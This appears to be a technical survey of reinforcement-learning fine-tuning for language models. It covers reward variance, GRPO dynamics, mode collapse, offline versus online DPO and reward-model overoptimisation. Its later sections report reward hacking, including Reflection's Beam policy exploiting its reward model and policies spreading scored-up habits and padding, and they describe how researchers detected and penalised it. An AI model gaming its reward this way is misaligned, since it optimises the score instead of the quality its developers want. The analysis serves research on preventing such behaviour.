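| Trained on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Step rewards made a large difference for the unmodified model but almost none for the model that already succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Some of the unmodified model's later solutions combined partial arguments differently from the reference solution.

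The starting success rate doesn't fully explain where pass-or-fail training stalled. The unmodified model began at 3.9% and reached about 10%, while Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% on the film quotation and reached nearly 100%. Credit assignment may account for some of the difference. Every successful quotation contains the same words, so each success reinforces the same tokens. Successful solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods and include irrelevant or mistaken steps, and rewarding the whole solution reinforces those steps along with the useful ones. But the two experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so this explanation is uncertain.

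The AIME experiment also can't separate the two benefits of step rewards. The rewards gave unsuccessful attempts different scores, which helps when complete solutions are rare, and they rewarded particular pieces of reasoning. A single score at the end for the number of intermediate results reached might have worked equally well. The judge had an accurate list of these results for the one problem it graded, whereas a trained process reward model has to judge steps in problems that weren't in its training data. Clay and colleagues note that earlier work with such models had mixed results.

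Even accurate partial credit did not always lead to a complete solution. The model trained to avoid the answer raised its average step reward to about 0.6, so it was reaching some of the intermediate results. However, none of its 128 final attempts was correct.

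## How fast training converges, and to what

A policy can earn rewards from the first step of on-policy training and still improve slowly. How fast it improves depends on how much the rewards differ among the answers it is likely to give. If a reward model scores those answers nearly alike, training changes their probabilities slowly, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

### Reward variance and a minimum training time

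Reward variance measures these differences. For one prompt, it is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers sampled independently from the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low variance makes training slow. For rewards between -1 and +1, the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

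constant · (reward variance)^(-1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts, measured under the starting policy. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters.

Earlier work had shown that the gradient shrinks with the variance. But a gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues had to show that the higher derivatives of the objective shrink too.

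The formula doesn't include the reward model's accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.001, 0 and -0.001 rank three answers in the same order as 1, 0 and -1, but their variance is a million times smaller and the minimum time is 100 times longer. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would fix this example, but it wouldn't help if the reward model used most of its range on answers that the policy never writes. A reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

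Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy instead of the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they trained the policy on each with RLOO.

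| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
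| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. After one pass over the prompts, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain better than either did alone, with a correlation of 0.94.

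Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the true gain, but this is weak evidence about reward models in general, because there were only six and the researchers had built one specifically to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. They note that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models.

In the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall because of reward hacking. A second experiment, with publicly available reward models, showed that high variance isn't enough without accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

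In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) looked for a better test of reward models than plain accuracy. Training makes an answer less likely if it scores below the policy's average, so ranking such an answer above a better one often does little harm. They therefore left these mistakes out of their measure and compared 13 reward models on each of four language models. The measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

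### Why verdicts work best near an acceptance rate of one half

Two-valued rewards can have more variance than any other reward with the same range and mean. If rewards lie between -1 and +1 and have mean m, their variance is the average of r² minus m². Since r² can't exceed 1, the variance is at most

1 - m²

and it reaches this limit only if every reward is +1 or -1. For verdicts with an acceptance rate of p, the mean is 2p - 1 and the variance is 4p(1 - p). That is 1 at p = 0.5, but 0.36 at p = 0.1 and only 0.04 at p = 0.01. The variance is equally small when the policy fails 1% of the time.

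A graded reward can have more variance than verdicts on the same answers because its mean is usually different. If a reward model's scores for the policy's answers were spread evenly between -1 and +1, their variance would be one third whatever the acceptance rate, p. Verdicts would have more variance than these scores when p was between about 9% and 91%, and less outside that range.

Extra variance helps only if it reflects differences between answers. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a way to randomly convert graded rewards between 0 and 1 into binary ones. An answer with a reward of 0.7, for example, counts as a success with probability 0.7. The conversion leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged. If every answer had a reward of 0.5, the random labels would have the highest possible variance but would not help the policy improve.

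### The smallest example

The effect of the acceptance rate is easiest to calculate for a policy with a single logit θ, which gives an acceptable answer with probability p = σ(θ). With rewards of +1 and -1, the expected reward is 2p - 1. Its derivative with respect to θ is 2p(1 - p), so gradient ascent moves θ at that rate. Since p itself changes by p(1 - p) for each unit of θ,

dp/dt = 2p²(1 - p)²

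The factor p(1 - p) appears twice in the equation, so when acceptable answers are rare, the gradient is small and each change in the logit also has little effect on the probability. Integrating the equation gives about 54 time units to reach p = 0.5 from p = 0.01, but only 6.6 from p = 0.1. Nearly half of the 54 units pass before p reaches 0.02. Clay and colleagues' successful film-quotation run had a similar slow start.

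GRPO speeds up the early part by dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Averaged over many samples, the plain verdict update is

2p(1 - p) · (average ∇ log π of accepted answers - average ∇ log π of rejected answers)

In Bay and Yearick's formula for GRPO, the weight on the same contrast is √(p(1 - p)). At p = 0.01, this weight is 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the earlier one, so GRPO's update is five times as large. In the single-logit example, GRPO's weighting cuts the time from 54 units to about 20.

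MaxRL goes further by maximising log p instead of p. Ramasubramanian and colleagues explain that this weights each prompt's gradient by 1/p. The table compares the three, all with the same speed at p = 0.5.

| Change in p | Plain verdicts | Divided by standard deviation | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 506 | 63 | 7.9 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 | 54 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 54 | 20 | 103 |

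MaxRL is the slowest of the three above one half, where it gives less weight to prompts that the policy has nearly mastered.

These times assume exact gradients, tiny steps, no KL penalty and a single prompt with its own logit. In practice the trainer samples only a few answers per prompt, and at p = 0.01 most groups of eight contain no success. Sampling also limits MaxRL's weight. With N answers per prompt, Ramasubramanian and colleagues' estimator has an average weight of (1 - (1 - p)^N)/p, which can't exceed N. At p = 0.001 and N = 16, the average weight is about 16 instead of 1,000. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so progress on easy prompts may raise p on hard ones faster than the example suggests.

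For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of training but not its direction. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, without clipping, GRPO's expected update is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a function of the acceptance rate p. With several prompts, the direction also changes, because prompts with very high or very low acceptance rates gain weight relative to the rest.

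### Stalling on a mediocre answer

Razin and colleagues' bound uses the variance at the start of training, which can disappear along the way. Suppose a policy gives the best answer with probability 0.001 and a mediocre one with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 1 for the best, 0.8 for the mediocre and -1 for everything else. If each answer has its own logit, that logit grows at a rate of

π(y) · (reward of y - average reward)

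The average reward is -0.82. The best answer's logit therefore grows at a rate of 0.0018 and the mediocre one's at 0.16, about 90 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, so the rewards hardly vary and training stalls.

If the mediocre answer also got -1, its logit would fall slightly and the best answer's would rise at a rate of 0.002. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error, since the wrong reward keeps the policy from getting stuck. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough. The result assumes exact gradients and answers that don't share features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning it may not hinder learning the best one.

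They also tested the idea with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt carried two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the starting model, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In some such cases, however, the model learned both quickly with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

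Training can stall even when the starting model often gives the best answer. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, so sampling a few answers and keeping the best would solve it. Yet REINFORCE with exact gradients leads to what they call coverage collapse: the best answer first becomes exponentially rare while the expected reward rises steadily, and recovering takes exponentially many steps.

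A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the best answer from becoming very rare. The penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the highest possible reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back significantly only after the best answer has already become very rare.

Verdicts avoid this form of collapse on a single prompt. Their expected reward rises only when the acceptance rate rises, so with exact gradients the policy can't increase its reward while making acceptable answers less likely overall. When several prompts share parameters, the policy could still improve on some and get worse on others.

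Huang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reference model regularly with the latest policy and keep the penalty strong. If training solves each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp( t · r(x, y) / β )

Ten rounds with β = 1 lead to the same policy as a single round with β = 0.1, but each round makes only a small change. After t rounds, the expected reward is at most β · log(C) / t below the maximum, where C is the number of samples the starting model needs on average to produce a best answer. With C = 6 and β = 1, the shortfall after 100 rounds is at most 0.018.

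Real training solves each round only approximately. Huang and colleagues prove that it still converges at nearly the same rate if the errors are small enough, and show that versions of PPO and GRPO with resets can make them that small in a polynomial number of steps. These proofs cover models that train only a final layer on frozen features, with rewards that are linear in the same features. Resetting also has a practical drawback, because no penalty then keeps the policy close to the original model.

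### Where GRPO settles on verdicts

With a fixed reference model and a KL penalty, we can calculate where training on verdicts ends. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, did this for GRPO. In each round, the policy's current acceptance rate p sets the advantages, and training then finds the best policy for those advantages under the penalty. The advantages of accepted and rejected answers differ by 1/√(p(1 - p)), so after the round

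odds of acceptance = (odds under the reference model) · exp( 1 / (β√(p(1 - p))) )

The full formula adds a small constant to p(1 - p) to avoid division by zero. Mroueh proves that if the acceptance rate converges, it converges to a value higher than the reference model's.

For the same reference model, which gives an acceptable answer 20% of the time, GRPO with β = 1 raises the acceptance rate to 75% in the first round. The rate then falls to 72% and 70% and settles at 68%. Plain rewards of +1 and -1 would give 65% with the same β. With β = 0.5, plain rewards would give 93%, but GRPO passes 99.99% in its second round. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as the policy improves, so the advantages grow while the penalty stays the same. The KL penalty in GRPO is therefore weaker than β suggests whenever most answers get the same verdict.

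The acceptance rate doesn't always settle. If it starts at 0.1% with β = 5, it rises to about 35% in the first round, because a rare success has a very large advantage. The advantages are then much smaller, so the penalty pulls the rate down to 0.15%. The next round raises it to 14%, and it keeps swinging. Mroueh's condition for the rate to settle near a given value is that β is large enough.

Mroueh then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with groups of 16 and β = 0.1. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly reached 100% on some questions and oscillated on others. It barely moved on questions where the model had never succeeded.

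These patterns resemble the theory's predictions, but the final average is well below them. With β = 0.1, the formula predicts a success rate near 100% even for a question that the reference model gets right one time in a million. The calculation leaves out clipping and assumes that every round reaches the exact best policy for each question separately, which a small network in a short run is far from doing. The formula is a better guide to the direction in which GRPO moves the policy than to its final accuracy.

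### Which accepted answers survive

An acceptance rate near 100% does not determine which acceptable answers the policy gives. Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies maximise a two-valued reward, since any division of the probability among accepted answers earns the same reward. A vanishing KL penalty selects the policy described earlier, which keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions. Without a penalty, the result depends on the path of training.

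Solving the training equations for exact gradients shows that training favours the acceptable answer that was more common at the start. Suppose a policy gives two acceptable answers 30% and 10% of the time and an unacceptable one 60% of the time. Both acceptable answers have the same advantage, but each logit's growth is also proportional to the answer's probability, so the first answer's logit initially grows three times as fast as the second's.

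| | First accepted answer | Second accepted answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate of 90% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate of 99% | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Original proportions kept | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The ratio between the accepted answers grows from 3 to 8 and then to 24, although they receive the same reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up without changing the path. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same outcome in a simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs, where nearly all the probability ended up on the one the policy initially preferred.

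A KL penalty opposes this drift but doesn't remove its cause. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the drift to maximizing expected reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability so that training reinforces common and rare outcomes equally when their rewards are equal. Another common remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for randomness in general. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that this lowers correctness, and proposes a method that aims to preserve variety only among correct solutions.

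Researchers usually measure lost diversity in reasoning with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has only one approach to each problem, its Pass@k rises little as k grows. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists several studies in which diversity fell during reinforcement learning or even supervised fine-tuning, and others that found similar losses outside reasoning.

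The gradient of MaxRL's objective is the sum of the gradients of Pass@k over every k, each divided by k, so MaxRL rewards the policy for solving a problem within many attempts as well as in one. TailRL extends this to graded rewards. On a task of locating items in a computer interface, Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that TailRL needed 4 to 8 samples per test item to match RLOO's result with 1,024.

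### Rewarding successes or penalising failures

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the +1 and -1 rewards separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight answers per problem. One version used only the correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another used only the incorrect ones, with a reward of -1. The table gives Pass@k in percent.

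| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalising only failures raised accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and kept Pass@256 on MATH at the untrained model's level. Rewarding only successes lowered Pass@256 by nearly six points. The entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their randomness, stayed near its starting level with failures only and dropped rapidly with successes only. The AIME differences at k = 256 are less certain, because the test has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points.

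Zhu and colleagues explain the result through the logits of individual tokens. Rewarding a token raises its logit and lowers all the others, including those that would have led to a different correct solution. Penalising a token lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the alternatives that were already most likely gain the most. The penalty is small for tokens with a probability close to one, such as those dictated by ordinary grammar, and it ends once the model stops making mistakes.

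This can't be the whole explanation, because the two rewards differ only by a constant, which doesn't change the average update on the policy's own answers. The difference in results must come from training on a limited number of samples and from details such as the several updates that Zhu and colleagues made on each batch.

Training only on successes can make equally likely correct answers drift apart by chance. Suppose a policy gives each of two correct answers, A and B, 45% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time, and training samples one answer per step. With successes only, sampling A raises A's logit by 0.55 and lowers B's by 0.45, and sampling B does the reverse. The gap between their logits therefore changes by 1, in a random direction, on 90% of steps. With failures only, 90% of steps change nothing, and the other 10% raise both logits by 0.45, which leaves the gap unchanged.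 The average change in A's logit is initially 0.045 per step with either method. Once one answer is ahead, the tendency to favour the more common answer widens the gap.

Subtracting the average reward reduces this noise. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct answer in the example would have an advantage of only 0.1, so each random step would be a tenth as large. This may be why GRPO lost less variety on MATH than training on successes alone. When p is low, the many different failures become the main source of noise instead.

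Training can visibly change a model even when the reward contains no information. Clay and colleagues gave answers random rewards between 0 and 1. On a narrow set of prompts, such training can improve a model that already tends to answer correctly, because it reinforces whatever the model samples most often. On a broad set, it made the outputs more random and degraded the model's abilities.

The last row of the table comes from a weighted version of the plain method. Each success gets a tenth of the weight of a failure, so successes carry about 15% of the total weight when 63% of answers are correct. That is close to the share that worked best for TOPR on stored solutions. On a second model, Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, penalising failures reached 94.0% accuracy on MATH, against 93.9% for GRPO, while rewarding only successes did not improve the model. Both are Qwen models with strong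 mathematical training. Penalising failures redistributes probability according to the model's existing probabilities, so it should work less well when those are poor.

### When every answer is acceptable

Once a policy always gives acceptable answers, plus-one and minus-one labels no longer change it, but a reward model's graded scores still do. Suppose the policy gives two acceptable answers equally often, and a reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.7. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. Without a penalty, training continues until the policy gives the first answer almost every time.

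The small gap between the scores slows training only if the trainer uses the raw scores. In the single-logit calculation, raising the first answer's probability from 50% to 99% takes about 540 time units with raw scores. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation reduces this to 20, the same as with labels of +1 and -1. It would also take 20 if the scores were 0.701 and 0.700.

If the higher score reflects a clearer explanation, the policy keeps improving after a fixed label would have stopped providing a useful signal. If it reflects only a bias, such as the preference for length mentioned earlier, the policy loses a good alternative. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone which is happening, and faster training gives them less time to notice.

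## Judging new answers: coverage, drift and reward hacking

As training changes a policy, its answers grow less like those in the original dataset. They may become longer, use more lists or contain mistakes that no annotator has seen. Fixed labels don't apply to these new answers, and a reward model's scores become less reliable the more the answers differ from its training data. Coverage, which is how well a dataset represents the answers a policy writes, can therefore be good at the start of a run and poor by the end.

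### One run under each signal

Suppose a policy gives the scattering answer 10% of the time, the sea answer 40% of the time and unlabelled answers the other 50%. A developer trains it with DPO on one pair that accepts the scattering answer and rejects the sea answer. DPO's loss depends only on how much the accepted answer's probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. Both outcomes in this table have the same loss because the ratio of scattering answers to sea answers has grown tenfold in each.

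| | Scattering answer | Sea answer | Unlabelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Outcome 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Outcome 2 | 1% | 0.4% | 98.6% |

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that accepted and rejected answers often both become less likely during direct alignment training. In their experiments, win rates at first rose as the accepted answers lost probability, then fell once that probability had dropped past a certain point. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the labelled data, which contains no information about whether those answers are any good.

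A reward model trained on similar judgements can score the unlabelled answers, so training can favour the good ones. But it also favours answers that the reward model overrates. If true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, an answer that scores s points above average has an expected true quality of

s · (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of errors)

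above average. When both variances are 1, a lead of 2 points in the score corresponds to 1 point of quality. If the errors' standard deviation grows to 3 as the answers move away from the data, the same lead corresponds to only 0.2 points. True quality can also fall if the features that raise the score make answers worse, as padding does.

### How often to write new answers

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the same judges throughout and varied how old the answers were. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on user requests, with the reward model Athene-RM-8B as the judge, and separately on mathematics problems, with a checking program instead. For DPO, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each request with the lowest-scoring one, and a correct solution to each problem with an incorrect one.

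In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the answers. In the semi-online runs, the researchers copied the current policy into the answer generator every 5, 10 or 100 steps, and in the online runs they did so at every step. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two chat benchmarks in the table.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
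| DPO, new answers every 100 steps | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, new answers every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new answers every 5 steps | not tested | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved about a quarter of online DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and just over half of its gain on MATH500. The shortfall was large even though the offline answers came from the model itself. Other models' answers might have covered the policy's answers less well from the start.

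On mathematics, generating new answers every 100 steps worked as well as generating them at every step. For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found training at that interval too unstable. With GPT-4o as the judge, ArenaHard scores suggest that even 10 steps was too long, but with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, the scores for 10 steps and one step were almost the same. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered less than whether the answers were recent.

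Scoring new answers improves the policy only on the kinds of prompts used in training. Online DPO on user requests alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. When training on user requests followed training on mathematics, the score fell from 58.7 to 33.3. Training on both at once, with a separate judge scoring the answers to each kind of prompt, gave 57.3 on MATH500 and slightly better chat results than training on requests alone.

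Earlier comparisons found smaller differences. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 on five preference datasets. On each dataset, they compared DPO with PPO guided by a reward model trained on the same data. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points in safety, but almost entirely because of one dataset. On the other four, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

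PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in whether they train on new or old answers. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of these differences by adding a version that applies DPO's loss to new answers, with a reward model choosing the better answer in each pair. They started with 50,000 preference pairs per task and used tasks for which a program can calculate the true reward.

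| Task | DPO on stored pairs | PPO with reward model | DPO loss on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use many different nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
| Use words from a list of 30 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Write text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | 0.08 | -0.20 | 0.22 |
| Solve arithmetic expressions step by step | -17.1 | -13.2 | -3.5 |

With the same loss and original judgements, new answers gave a higher true reward on all four tasks. PPO did worse than offline DPO on two of them, so using a reward model and new answers doesn't guarantee an improvement. The models were small, with 125 million parameters on three of the tasks and 1.3 billion on arithmetic.

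### Making stored answers work as well

Liu and colleagues offer the main counter-argument. They closed the gap between offline and online training by regularly updating the reference model and clipping each token's ratio before it entered the loss. Their clipping range, 0.22 to 4.48, is almost the same as offline PPO's, but because their reference is only a few steps old, the clipping limits only the policy's most recent movement rather than its movement over the whole run.

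Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the results were as poor as those from ordinary offline training. Updating every four steps worked as well as updating every step. The new reference has to be the policy from just before the latest training step. Copying the policy after the step makes the two models identical, which gave worse results.

The adjusted method also saves time. It took about twice as long as plain offline GRPO, while online GRPO took more than 12 times as long. On mathematics, Liu and colleagues generated answers every 64 steps instead of every step, keeping the total number of answers the same. Plain GRPO got significantly worse, but the adjusted version matched online GRPO's accuracy of 59.3% on MATH500. In the mathematics experiments, updating the reference model at every step made training collapse, so it needed to stay fixed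 for 12 to 24 steps at a time.

These results show that stored answers can sometimes replace new ones, but they don't show that fixed human labels can replace a reward model. In the chat experiments, the reward model ArmoRM ranked both the stored answers and the new ones in the online runs. The mathematics runs still used new answers, but less often.

Coverage also affected the results. Liu and colleagues divided the stored answers into quarters by average log-probability per token under the starting model. Training on the least likely quarter, where the typical token had a probability between about 36% and 70%, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Developers can check these probabilities before training, though Liu and colleagues describe the pattern as empirical, not guaranteed.

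Their findings also suggest that some of the offline run's deficit in Lanchantin's table may have come from the old reference model, which never changed during the run, rather than from the old answers.

### Why a separate reward model helps at all

Training a reward model on a file of comparisons adds no human judgements to those in the file, and neither does using the model to score newly generated answers. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why this approach still works better than training directly on the comparisons.

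DPO minimises the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model does, with the scores written in terms of the policy. In the ideal case, where the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores and training always finds the exact optimum, DPO and training against the reward model provably produce the same policy.

Swamy and colleagues found that online DPO beat offline DPO at summarising Reddit posts, even though both used the same starting Pythia models, data and loss. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new pair. Its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller parts of the dataset. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for new summaries hardly helped, so the advantage didn't come only from having more examples.

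Their preferred explanation is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a judge only needs to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will need fewer comparisons than a policy. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that scores well under that simple reward model, which rules out many policies that also fit the data.

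A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. When two networks started from the same model, the one that gave each summary a single score ranked unseen pairs more accurately than the one that computed its score from the policy's token probabilities, as DPO does.

Swamy and colleagues then tested tasks where judging should be no simpler than writing. When they limited summaries to two words, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. In another test, they used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures word overlap with a stored summary. To judge by ROUGE-L, a network must have learned the stored summary, so it could also write it. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

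Coverage could also explain the two-word result, because a policy has few plausible two-word summaries and the stored pairs could cover most of them. The ROUGE-L test is harder to explain this way because its summaries were longer.

### True quality rises, then falls

A reward model helps only while its scores follow true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how long that lasts. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels, then optimised against the proxy while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold reward followed

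gold reward = d · (a - b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The derivative is zero at d = exp(a/b - 1), where the gold reward peaks. At d = exp(a/b), the whole gain is gone. That is 2.7 times the distance in d, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold reward is 1 at a KL of 1, peaks at 1.36 at a KL of 7.4 and drops to zero at a KL of about 55. The proxy's score keeps rising over this whole range, so the developer can't find the peak by watching that score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats how far a developer should let KL rise as a function of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, since both the gold-reward curve and where it peaks must depend on that number.

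Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed the same rise and fall with recent models. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and separately as a story writer, using one based on readers' preferences. They estimated true quality with outside benchmarks.

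In a second version of each run, another language model read 32 of the policy's answers every five steps and wrote a rule against each habit that the reward model seemed to score highly. A judge model then gave every answer a yes-or-no verdict on each current rule, and each violation subtracted 0.5 points from the reward model's graded score.

| Task and reward | Benchmark, best checkpoint | Benchmark, final checkpoint | Reward-model score, steps 150 to 200 |
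|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The runs with lower reward-model scores did better on the benchmarks. Penalties improved the best checkpoint as well as the last one, so early stopping alone would not have given the same result. Some over-optimisation remained, since the benchmark scores still fell a little after their peak.

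Without penalties, individual habits spread through the policy's answers. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The problem is hard to see in any single answer because starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless by itself.

Reflection describes how such habits grow under GRPO. If a share q of answers has the habit, and those answers score g standard deviations above the others, the log-odds of the habit grow at a rate proportional to

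g · q · (1 - q)

The policy with a single logit shows the same pattern. If g stays constant, a habit takes about three and a half times as long to spread from 1% to 10% of answers as from 10% to 90%. Reward hacking can therefore seem sudden even though the reward model scored the habit higher from the start. Reflection measures q and g before training to predict which habits will spread, and it used such predictions to reduce template-like answers and unnecessary formatting.

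### Three versions of Beam's training

To train Beam for open-ended conversation, Reflection used a generative reward model, a language model that compared each new answer with a stored answer from another model and returned one of five verdicts. In the first version, the policy's rating in Reflection's separate tests peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. In the second version, the rating levelled off early. In the final version, it rose throughout training and finished above all the earlier runs.

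Between the first and second versions, Reflection switched to stronger judges and better stored answers. If the stored answers were too weak, the policy beat them almost every time, and the rewards hardly varied. Between the second and third, Reflection fixed particular forms of reward hacking. For example, the model had learned from tasks that required asking a customer for missing details to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection added penalties for needless content and for asking instead of answering, and sized each penalty by how often its detector agreed with human labels. It also subtracted a length penalty, because the reward model scored longer answers higher.

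The changes came in groups, so the three versions don't show how much each change contributed. There is better evidence that the final gain was real. Human raters preferred Beam to the model GLM 5.2 in 56.3% of comparisons, close to the 56.5% that Reflection's automated tests predicted.

Reflection also collected human judgements of the latest model's answers every two weeks. For early versions, the raters' overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request, but for later versions staying focused mattered more. A reward model trained only on the early judgements would have kept rewarding extra material after people had stopped wanting it. Singhal and colleagues likewise found that their reward model needed new labels during training to judge the policy's new answers accurately.

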